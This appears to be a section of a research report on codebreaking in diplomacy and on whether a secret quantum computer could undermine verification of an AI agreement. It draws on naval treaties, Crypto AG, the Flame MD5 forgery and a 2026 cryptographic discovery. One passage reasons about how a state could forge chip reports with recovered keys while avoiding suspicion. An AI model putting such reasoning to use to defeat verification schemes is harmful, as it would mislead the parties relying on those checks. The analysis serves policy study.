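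The case is better that the decrypts helped with the rest of the bargain. In July 1921 Hughes learned from them that Britain and Japan were not working together against him, which made it easier to refuse a British plan for a preliminary meeting in London. Later decrypts showed how much Japan cared about Guam and the Philippines. Senators had already told the American delegation that Congress would not pay to fortify the islands, so Hughes could trade away bases that would not have been built anyway. In January 1922, while the delegates argued over which islands the freeze covered, Japanese diplomats urged Tokyo in at least ten telegrams to accept the American and British terms. In one, Kato set out the other side's arguments for accepting.

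Hughes also had decrypts in a separate dispute with Japan over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea cables met. They showed that Japan would settle if the United States respected Japan's mandate to govern the island, and that Britain and France were becoming less supportive of Japan. Hughes pressed hard and got what he wanted for the cable to Guam, though the NSA judges that he had started from a weak position.

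### Britain reads every delegation in 1930

Britain's codebreakers were better than Yardley's in 1921, but they learned little about the Washington talks because the main telegrams between Tokyo and Washington did not pass over cables they could tap. A state with a quantum computer would also need access to the cables that carry the messages it wants to read.

When the naval powers met in London in 1930 to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, the delegations' cables ran through Britain. British codebreakers read the American, French, Italian and Japanese messages, mostly in real time. Japan's diplomats and naval officers were hiding messages from each other, and for several weeks the British understood the split between them better than either group did.

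Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, used this knowledge to break a deadlock over heavy cruisers. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and the United States would not formally concede it. Craigie secretly suggested to the Japanese that the Americans keep their right to 18 heavy cruisers but delay starting the last three until the treaty was about to expire. Japan would then have close to 70% in practice while the treaty lasted. Both sides accepted, and the Americans never suspected Craigie's part. Ferris thinks the solution was fairly obvious, so Craigie might have managed this without the decrypts, but with much more difficulty.

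This is probably the best evidence that secret codebreaking can help states agree, but it depended on unusually friendly conditions. The three governments wanted a treaty and had few real secrets from one another, and Craigie sought terms they could all accept. British leaders also knew from the decrypts how worried Tokyo was about its finances, but chose to mention this only gently. A more ruthless government could have used the same telegrams to demand a harsher ratio.

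Some of the intelligence misled its readers. The British feared a plot to wreck the conference because a French diplomat in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to hold out over submarines. He was acting without his government's approval, and Japan's foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, had little regard for him. When decrypts showed that the Japanese navy opposed the cruiser compromise, Britain and the United States pressed Tokyo to overrule the navy. The pressure annoyed the Japanese who already supported the deal, and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald later apologised for it.

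The British also failed to discover that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted, a combined excess of some 35,000 tons. This was the most important fact for compliance. Ferris leaves open whether the navy had cheated or was inexperienced at designing such ships. Japan's civilian negotiators did not know about the extra weight, so their telegrams could not have revealed it. Similarly, someone reading every message sent by the negotiators of an AI agreement could miss a secret training run if the negotiators did not know about it.

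### Yardley's book

In 1929 Henry Stimson, by then secretary of state, withdrew the bureau's funding. Yardley lost his job as the Depression began, and in June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described how he had read Japan's telegrams ten years earlier. The book caused an uproar in Japan, where thousands of people bought the translation and one headline read "Treachery at the Washington Conference". Many officials blamed Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the talks and had not changed the code. His opponents used the charge to attack the whole cabinet.

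Japan also improved its security. The Foreign Ministry asked to buy 138 copies of the book as a warning to its embassies. It also turned increasingly to cipher machines, according to NSA's *Red and Purple* (2021). In October 1931 the US Navy reported that a foreign power, evidently Japan, had completely changed its systems, and that solving the new ones would take all its codebreakers at least two years. Kahn thinks Japan would have moved to machines anyway. The US Army solved the diplomatic machine fairly quickly once it started work on it in 1936, so the loss was not permanent.

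The damage to trust is harder to measure. Ferris argues that the revelations, together with news of the pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited both naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them, and helped lead Japan to the Pacific War. The attacks on Shidehara are well documented. The contribution to the war is much less certain, since Japan was also suffering from the Depression, and its army seized Manchuria that September on its own initiative. Some Japanese took the news calmly. The *Japan Times* regarded codebreaking as normal practice and blamed the Foreign Office for failing to prevent it.

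Hughes had left office long before any of this happened. The Japanese moderates who had compromised with him suffered most of the political damage, and the United States still needed them in 1931. A state that secretly uses quantum codebreaking to read its partners' messages and get better terms risks the same delayed harm, because its partners may later decide that they never negotiated as equals.

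### The Zimmermann telegram

In 1917 Britain used a decrypted telegram to accuse Germany. On 16 January the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent the telegram to his envoy in Mexico by way of Washington. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, and if this brought the United States into the war, Zimmermann wanted an alliance with Mexico. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, soon had a partial text, which the Foreign Office historians reproduce in *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017). Britain badly wanted the United States in the war, and the telegram was about the best evidence of German hostility it could have hoped for.

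*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an NSA history, describes three obstacles to Britain's use of the telegram. Britain had to hide from Germany that it could read German codes, and from the Americans that it was tapping their diplomatic traffic, over which they had let Germany send the message. The decoded text also had gaps that might make the Americans doubt it. Captain Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, dealt with all three by obtaining the copy that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City. That copy was in an older code, which Room 40 could read more fully, and Britain could plausibly claim to have found it in Mexico.

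The American government could check the contents for itself instead of taking Britain's word. The British supplied details of the older code, which American officials used to find the message in a US cable company's records and verify it (Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*). Britain had never handled that copy of the message.

The public had neither. When newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March, some that opposed entering the war called it a British fake, as Andrews recounts. The governments had put out a false story about its origin, which gave sceptics a real reason for suspicion. On 3 March Zimmermann told American journalists that the telegram was genuine. This settled the question for most people, although a few doubters found his admission so odd that they became more suspicious.

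The United States declared war on 6 April. The telegram hardened American opinion, but German submarines were sinking American ships in the same weeks, and nobody can say whether Congress would have voted for war without it. The evidence is firmer on how the telegram was authenticated. Officials believed it because they could check it against their own records, while much of the public waited for a confession. Today, a government accused on the basis of a decrypted order would have little reason to confess, as Zimmermann did, when it could try denying that the order was genuine.

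### Car telephones and missile tests

The United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from 1969 to 1979. During the first round, Americans in the Moscow embassy were listening to Soviet leaders' calls on their limousine telephones. The National Security Archive's *CIA and Signals Intelligence* (2015) dates the operation, code-named Gamma Gupy, to the late 1960s and early 1970s. But Burnham (1985) reported in *The New York Times* that it had begun around 1960 and had revealed that some leaders were seriously ill and others had drinking problems. After word of the operation leaked, the calls stopped, and when they resumed the voices were scrambled.

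Knowing who was ill might have helped the Americans judge who could make a decision, but it would not have shown them how many missiles Moscow would accept. The claim that intercepted car telephone calls shaped the terms of SALT I, signed in 1972, is therefore weak. The leak did not stop the talks, but it deprived the Americans of a source, much as Yardley's book had.

The two sides treated the interception of missile telemetry differently. Telemetry is the stream of radio measurements that a missile sends its engineers during a test flight, and each side recorded the other's. Acceleration is especially useful because it equals thrust divided by mass. In an invented example, an engine with a steady thrust of 50,000 newtons accelerates the upper part of a missile at 10 metres per second squared, and the acceleration jumps to 12.5 when an object separates. The mass has fallen from 5,000 to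 4,000 kilograms, so the object has a mass of 1,000 kilograms. From many such readings, analysts could estimate how many warheads a missile carried and how heavy they were.

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited these features, and neither side would allow inspectors at its missile bases. The negotiators therefore had to decide how much telemetry each side could hide. The treaty's common understandings, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. A side could encrypt the readings from a new guidance system, for instance, but not those needed to check a limit on the missile's weight.

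The compromise was ingenious but seriously flawed, because the country testing the missile decided first what the other side needed. If the other side objected, it might have to reveal which signals it had been using, and so how good its listening stations were. The Americans complained repeatedly about Soviet encryption. When President Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, he listed the encryption among the Soviet violations, alongside a second new type of missile and too many launchers (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The encryption clearly contributed to the mistrust, but Reagan had opposed the treaty before he took office and might well have dropped it anyway.

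The next treaty, START I, was stricter. Signed in 1991 and reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, it required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests, banned encryption with a few exceptions, and made the testing side hand over recordings afterwards. Neither government had to hide that it was listening or guess which signals it might lose next. These rules are strong evidence that reading another state's signals can support an agreement when both sides have accepted the practice. The members of an AI agreement could similarly list which chip logs must stay readable, and experience with START suggests that they should do so signal by signal.

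### Crypto AG

In the telemetry case each side used its own receivers, but many governments have had to trust equipment made by someone else. From the 1950s, dozens of them bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* reports customers in more than sixty countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran and Libya.

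The agencies arranged for many of the machines to use encryption that looked sound to buyers but that agency codebreakers could break quickly, according to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which drew on internal CIA and BND histories. They hid their ownership of the company behind a law firm in Liechtenstein, and most employees did not know who owned it. In 1975 the company sold machines worth more than 51 million Swiss francs, about $19 million at the time, and the two agencies shared the profits, according to the German broadcaster DW.

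The operation's own staff nearly exposed it. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, suspected the link to German intelligence. He visited Damascus several times to deal with complaints and apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. In 1977 the NSA noticed it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the company's chief executive fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll (The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*).

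The agencies had this access during at least one major negotiation. Miller reports that the NSA was monitoring President Sadat's messages to Cairo in 1978, while President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David. The talks led to a peace treaty that has lasted. But the internal histories give little detail about how anyone used the intelligence, so we can't tell whether it changed the terms or whether Carter would have done as well without it. The histories are similarly vague about the Falklands War of 1982, when the United States passed intelligence from Argentina's Crypto machines to Britain.

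### Libya in 1986 and the disclosure of 2020

On 5 April 1986 a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed three people and injured more than 200. Nine days later, as American aircraft attacked Libya, Reagan said on television that he had irrefutable proof of Libyan responsibility. He described Libyan messages, saying that on 25 March Tripoli had ordered an attack and that on 4 April its embassy in East Berlin had reported that the bombing would take place the next morning.

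Reagan needed to justify an air strike, and he gave more detail about Libya's telegrams than the FBI had dared to give a jury about Venona. Libyan officials could compare the dates he gave with their own telegrams. According to *The intelligence coup of the century*, The News International's reprint of part of Miller's investigation, Reagan appears to have endangered the whole Crypto operation. Iran knew that Libya used the same machines and grew more suspicious of its own. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the company's owners. The BND soon sold its share to the CIA, which kept the business going until 2018.

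After the Cold War, American officials obtained files from the Stasi, the East German secret police, that supported the accusation. The files recorded a meeting between Libyans and East Germans on 26 March 1986, the day after the order that Reagan had described, and indicated that the Stasi had known of the attack and condoned it (an NSA history released by the National Archives). But this evidence emerged years after the air strike. In April 1986, other governments had to decide whether to believe Reagan, who would not publish the messages themselves.

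Newspapers and broadcasters revealed who owned Crypto AG in February 2020. Official reactions abroad were muted, perhaps because former customers did not want to discuss what they had lost, and there is little evidence that the news damaged any particular agreement. Switzerland suffered more embarrassment. A parliamentary inquiry found that its intelligence service had known since 1993, had used the weakness to read foreign messages itself and had not told the responsible minister (Swiss Parliament (2020)). One expert quoted by Swissinfo thought this clearly violated Swiss neutrality, while another said it depended on what the authorities had known.

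The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. The operation could succeed without them, since the messages of sixty less wary governments were worth reading. Verification of an AI agreement would depend most on acceptance by the most suspicious members. They would have good reason to ask who controls the firm that makes the chips and holds its root key, as states did with monitoring equipment for nuclear test bans. Crypto AG's Swiss location and good reputation did not protect its customers, and Syria's machines became secure only when an engineer looked inside them and changed how they worked.

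## Whether other states would notice

Other states might discover a secret quantum computer from how its owner used it or from the work of building it. In 2012 a researcher uncovered a secret codebreaking method by examining one of its results, a forged certificate in a spying program called Flame.

### How Flame forged Microsoft's signature

Iran's computer emergency team and two security laboratories, Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab, found the Flame malware in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It was large and complex, and its operators chose targets carefully, so a state almost certainly made it. It spread through local networks by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature.

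Flame's makers forged a Microsoft signature without Microsoft's private key. Stevens (2013), in *Counter-Cryptanalysis*, explains that they exploited MD5, an old hash function. Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004. A collision is a pair of messages with the same fingerprint, and a signer signs only the fingerprint, so a signature on one message is also valid for the other. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, one harmless and one that would let them sign software as Microsoft. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless one and copied the signature to the other. Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked this service.

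Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, had only the malicious certificate, so he could not compare its fingerprint with that of the harmless one. But in 2008 he had written a program that could recognise a collision from only one of the two messages.

MD5 processes a message in blocks of 64 bytes and puts each block through 64 steps. To make a collision, an attacker needs pairs of blocks whose differences cancel out by the end. Only a few patterns of differences are known to work, and each leaves a predictable difference, often none, at some step in the middle. Stevens's program tried about 220 combinations of pattern and step. For each, it worked out the missing block and ran it through the steps in both directions. If the two blocks gave the same result, they came from a collision attack. The chance of an ordinary block being wrongly flagged is about 222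 in 2^128.

The program took 0.03 seconds to find four such blocks in the certificate. It also reconstructed the differences at each step, which did not fit any published method. In all four blocks, for example, one intermediate value differed from its counterpart in all 32 bits, which would have been wasteful with the known techniques. Stevens concluded that Flame's makers had their own version of the attack. He said in CWI's announcement that designing it had "required world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later deduced considerably more about the method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

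The certificate was valid from February 2010, so the forgery may have worked for more than two years. Investigators found the forgery only because they had already found the spying program that carried it. A forged chip report would arrive through the normal channel and look like thousands of others, so nobody would have a similar reason to pick it out.

### Why a recovered key leaves no such trace

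Stevens could recognise the attack because a collision requires specially constructed data. A forger with a recovered private key can sign any message with ordinary software. Stevens does not discuss this case, but his reasoning implies that the signature would contain nothing unusual. As in the small-curve example, the same message and k give the same pair of numbers whoever signs. Some signers calculate k from the private key and the message instead of choosing it at random, but the forger can do that too.

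An investigator who knew that a chip report was false could conclude only that somebody else had the key. The investigator would probably look for a thief first, much as the German navy's investigators thought spies and radar were likelier explanations than a break in Enigma. Another possible explanation is that the chip used the same k, a secret number that should be new for each signature, for two different messages. Anyone with both signatures could then calculate the private key.

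A single theft could not explain false reports with valid signatures from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips made in different factories. A state hiding its codebreaking ability would therefore avoid suspicion by using few keys and choosing ones that a thief could plausibly have obtained.

### How long past secrets lasted

Governments have kept some cryptographic discoveries secret for decades, but this did not always put them far ahead of everyone else. The dates for the first two cases below come mainly from *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026), an essay by a quantum security consultant.

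| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Secret work revealed | Lead over outsiders | Time kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method now called RSA, at Britain's GCHQ | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, at IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Flame's collision attack | By early 2010 | 2007, in a different form | 2012 | None | At least 2 years |

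James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key encryption around 1970. Clifford Cocks then devised what became known as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson worked out a key exchange like Diffie–Hellman. Academics reinvented all of it within a few years, so for most of the 24 years that GCHQ kept the work secret, it was hiding only that it had been first.

Differential cryptanalysis gave those who first knew of it a much longer lead. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. IBM researchers discovered it while designing DES, which became the American encryption standard. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier work in 1994.

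A quantum computer would probably not stay secret for sixteen years. Differential cryptanalysis was an idea that a few people could keep to themselves when very few academics worked on ciphers. A CRQC would need a large engineering team and a lot of equipment, and many companies are openly trying to build similar machines. Flame may be a better guide to what happens when outsiders are working on the same problem. Stevens guesses that its makers started after academics had published the first attack of the kind Flame used, and he found part of their method less efficient than his own free software.

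### The dispute over hiding a quantum computer

Edward Parker, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone will build a CRQC in secret. *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption* (Parker, 2023) begins with a leak from 2019, when Google was about to announce that its quantum computer had solved a problem faster than any supercomputer could. A NASA employee accidentally put a draft of the paper online a month early, for only a few hours, and most experts had read it by the time Google published. The leak shows how fast news travels in the field, although Google already planned to publish the result and was not protecting a state secret.

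Parker mainly argues that a secret programme would have to stay far ahead of a well-funded industry. Companies need to describe their machines in some detail to attract customers, so potential victims would have warning. He also expects useful commercial machines to arrive before codebreaking ones, citing an estimate that simulating a catalyst for capturing carbon dioxide would take a fifth as many qubits as running Shor's algorithm. Even a government that built a codebreaking machine first would lose a lot of money by using it for spying instead of chemistry.

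This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Estimates of how many qubits codebreaking needs have since fallen about twentyfold on comparable hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a Google paper (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), also describes large savings in chemistry, so it is hard to say which use will come first. The commercial rewards may also be smaller than Parker assumed. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, still lists only two large uses, simulating physics and chemistry and breaking cryptography, and expects modest benefits elsewhere. A government that wanted its rivals' secrets might not care much about lost profits.

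Other people expect a state to hide a codebreaking quantum computer. In April 2024 Garfield Jones, an official at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, told a meeting that "once someone gets this CRQC, none of us will know", according to The Washington Times (2024). He compared the race to build one with the race for nuclear weapons. Grobman thinks a rival might stay silent, as the Allies did about Enigma, but also reports that Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, does not believe intelligence agencies are decades ahead of civilian researchers.

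Jones and Grobman give good reasons why a state would want to hide a CRQC, while Parker asks whether it could. They may all be right, since a government could try hard to keep the secret and succeed for only a year or two. Parker's conclusion is also narrower than his title, *It Won't Be a Secret*, suggests. He considers it highly unlikely that a hostile state could use a CRQC against unsuspecting victims for many years, but he accepts that some governments might be able to conceal the project.

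He adds that victims would not need proof, since most organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography once a CRQC seemed plausible. But this would do little to protect chips whose keys cannot be changed, so a CRQC kept secret for only two years could still seriously harm an AI agreement.

### Electricity, refrigerators and lasers

Parker also argued that a CRQC might be physically hard to hide because it could draw 125 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a typical coal-fired power station. *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer* (Parker and Vermeer, 2023) bases this figure on superconducting qubits, which have to be kept within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. A suitable refrigerator used about 26 kilowatts, and IBM was planning one that would hold 4,158 qubits, which gives roughly 6.25 watts per qubit. The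 best estimate at the time was that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key in about seven hours would take 20 million qubits, which would draw 125 megawatts at that rate.

Parker and Vermeer called the result extremely rough and could not tell whether it was too high or too low. The newer Google estimate is for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which is easier to break. Applying the same 6.25 watts per qubit to both gives:

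| | 2023 estimate, RSA-2048 | 2026 estimate, 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | 500,000 |
| IBM-style refrigerators | About 4,800 | About 120 |
| Power | 125 megawatts | About 3 megawatts |
| Time per key | About 7 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Electricity cost per key | $64,000 | About $75 |

A quantum computer that draws three megawatts uses about as much power as 4,500 H100 chips. A state could put it in a medium-sized data centre, and nobody would learn much from its electricity use.

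Other designs might need less equipment. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell to a million in 2025, 100,000 by February 2026 and 10,000 soon afterwards. The lowest figure comes from Oratomic, whose design holds individual atoms in place with lasers. A machine of this type would be slower, but it would not need a hall full of refrigerators.

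Purchases are probably a better clue than electricity use. Few companies make very large dilution refrigerators, so an order for 120 would be hard to miss. An intelligence agency could also look for unusual purchases of lasers, vacuum equipment and control electronics, or for a new building with its own cooling plant. But a state with a strong domestic industry could avoid foreign suppliers, and laboratories buy much of this equipment for ordinary research.

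According to Ivezic, much of the remaining work would leave no sign in trade records. A laboratory that already has enough qubits might still need faster error-correction software, better control systems or a more efficient version of Shor's algorithm. Its engineers could make these improvements on a machine that everyone already knew about. He quotes Oratomic's warning that progress "may not be externally visible". A rival that knew how many refrigerators a laboratory had could therefore still not know whether its machine could break a key.

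Staff movements have the same limitation. Parker notes that the leading experts know one another, and that others would notice if many of them left their jobs or stopped publishing, as happened during the Manhattan Project. He expects this clue to weaken as the industry grows and more of its work becomes commercially confidential. A government could also recruit the famous physicists' students instead.

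A less disciplined owner might reveal a CRQC by stealing cryptocurrency. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins whose public keys have been exposed for years, so anyone with a CRQC could work out the private keys and take them. A criminal might be tempted, but a state that wanted to read treaty messages would leave the coins alone, so their still being there is only weak evidence against secret government programmes.

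### When papers stop appearing

The best-known case of someone detecting a secret weapons programme from missing papers dates from 1942. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover two years earlier that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how other scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and hardly any new work on nuclear fission from the American and British physicists who had led the field. He wrote to Stalin that April, arguing that they must be working on a bomb in secret.

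Flerov was right, but he could not tell from his method how far the Americans had got. They did not even have a working reactor until December 1942. In 1941, Soviet spies had also obtained British findings about a bomb, and their reports probably did more than his letter to restart Soviet nuclear research.

Aaronson raised the same period of history in a blog post at the end of 2025, *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*. In February 1939 Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained fission in *Nature*. By March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, and sent their estimate only to the British authorities. Aaronson predicted that researchers would similarly stop publishing detailed estimates of what it would take to break real cryptography, and wrote that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already".

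Many readers took this as a hint that he knew something, but in the comments he gave a more mundane reason. Companies already rent out quantum computers over the internet, and a provider may not be able to tell whether a customer's physics simulation is really Shor's algorithm in disguise. Withholding the most efficient versions of the algorithm would hinder unsophisticated hackers. It would do little to stop a state that could build its own machine, so if estimates stopped appearing, that alone would not show that a state had one.

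Quantum computing is also a much larger and more commercial field than fission was in 1940. Flerov noticed that papers on nearly the whole subject had stopped appearing. Today thousands of papers would continue to appear even if a few laboratories held back their results on codebreaking. Ivezic points out that a laboratory with nothing to report and one forbidden to report would look the same from outside.

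*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop their AI research on cryptography. A lack of cryptography papers from those companies would therefore reflect a publicly known order.

### Google's attempt to withhold a circuit

Google tried a compromise when it announced its faster attack on elliptic curves in March 2026. The improvement was a more efficient way to add two points on a curve, the most demanding step of Shor's algorithm. Google published the number of qubits and operations the method needed but withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of operations. It instead provided a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof showed that Google had a circuit of the stated size that added points correctly in about 9,000 random tests.

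In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google consulted the US government first, and they urge other teams to do the same. They reason that defenders need to know how close the danger is, but that the details would help attackers.

The circuit stayed secret for about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published one with similar resource requirements and slightly fewer operations. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Schrottenloher worked out his circuit from the team's earlier papers. One of them described a more efficient way to multiply for an unrelated algorithm, which also worked here. Gidney adds that announcing a solution while keeping it secret attracts people to the problem and assures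 them that an answer exists. He now thinks researchers should publish openly.

Many cryptographers had favoured publishing codebreaking results from the start. In February the cryptographer Nadia Heninger persuaded Aaronson that such results should come out after a short delay, as software flaws do, because a loud public warning would make people upgrade sooner (Aaronson, *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*). When the Google paper appeared, he thought again of Frisch and Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the result. Other security experts told him that decades of experience favoured publishing (Aaronson, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*).

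Ivezic agrees that openness is better for defenders but expects governments and company lawyers to conclude the opposite. Schrottenloher knew that a solution existed, how large it was and whose papers to read. A laboratory that published nothing would have given him none of this information. Ivezic has also heard rumours that at least two companies are already withholding results, but says he has no proof.

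Gidney found the improvement about a year before his June 2026 post, and Google had it for roughly nine months before saying anything publicly. He attributes the delay partly to being busy with other projects and partly to the debate over whether to publish. An outsider who learned of the gap could easily have mistaken it for a sign of a government programme.

Secrets shared with many people are harder to keep. Many cryptographers had been told in confidence about a new quantum attack. In November 2026 one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Michael DeBono then used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched the hash. A state that kept its secret within one building would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

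Governments also give hints in their advice. Ivezic recommends watching what they restrict and how soon they want systems replaced, since officials may be acting on classified information. In 2015, years before post-quantum standards existed, the NSA stopped encouraging a move to elliptic curves. Ivezic considers this more revealing than any paper published that year. But eleven years later nobody has publicly demonstrated a CRQC, so anyone who took the change to mean that one was imminent was probably wrong. The agency's advice of December 2026 has prompted similar guesses.

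### What Snowden revealed about the NSA's programme

The public has had one good look inside a secret quantum programme. In January 2014 *The Washington Post* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showing that the agency wanted to build "a cryptologically useful quantum computer". The work was part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. Cartwright (2014) asked physicists for their views in *NSA keys into quantum computing*.

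Few people were surprised. In 2006 the NSA had openly helped set up a quantum research institute at the University of Maryland, and the documents described a classified effort there as well. Raymond Laflamme, a quantum theorist, said that if the agency had not been working on this, "they would not be doing their job".

The NSA was a very long way from breaking a key. It aimed to have full control of two semiconductor qubits by the end of September 2013, while a laboratory in Innsbruck had entangled 14 qubits made from charged atoms by 2010. Semiconductor qubits were harder to work with, however, and the physicist Jonathan Home thought the NSA was probably using silicon. If so, two qubits would have put it slightly ahead of published work on silicon, which had reached only one.

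This supports Rivest's view that intelligence agencies are not decades ahead, at least for the NSA in 2013. It is not evidence of what the agency has achieved since, or of what other countries have achieved. Physicists had correctly guessed that the programme existed, but they learned its budget and goals only because an insider took the documents, much as Moscow learned about Venona from its spies.

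## The undisclosed cryptographic discovery of December 2026

In autumn 2026, researchers at two American AI companies found a weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which told Britain. The public learned of the discovery in December and still does not know the details. Nobody involved claims to have a CRQC, and press reports say the attack runs on ordinary computers, so this is not a case of a secret quantum computer. But it shows how a few governments acted when they knew that some widely used keys were weaker than everyone else believed.

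### The warnings

In late November people speculated that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 30 November Anthropic published its theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but British officials and both companies say the attack is unrelated to the undisclosed discovery.

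On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised owners and operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that new national security purchases had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January anyway, so the timing was partly routine. But the NSA had not previously cited a new discovery as a reason to hurry.

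The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that recent "SI" advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". SI stands for super intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Both statements appeared on the NSA's website, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile them (The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026)). Valsorda suggests the threat might be immediate but not widespread if the attack cost so much that few organisations could afford to run it.

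Hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly said they strongly supported the government's guidance (Segal, 2026, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, first told people "do not ignore this" and then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Two of the eight companies had made the discovery, but nobody had yet said so publicly.

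Britain gave the firmest official confirmation. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He expected the attack to remain "the domain of national security" and out of reach of criminals. The NCSC urged organisations to act but kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

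On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to PQC in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the attack broke or only weakened them.

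Details began to emerge on 7 December, when *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). Anthropic had found the attack in October and OpenAI had largely replicated it in November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), which relays the report. Some of the newspaper's sources said the attack was more than theoretical and needed no quantum computer. One said it appeared to affect only a weaker version of ECC. The newspaper could not establish how severe the attack was, and neither company would discuss it.

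### How outsiders identified the weak curves

Valsorda had already reached much the same conclusion on 2 December by reading the NSA's advisory closely. The agency told organisations to list the algorithms they use and look particularly for any that were on neither of its approved lists, CNSA 1.0 (from 2015) and CNSA 2.0 (which covers PQC). Its examples of unlisted algorithms included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature method, and pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves.

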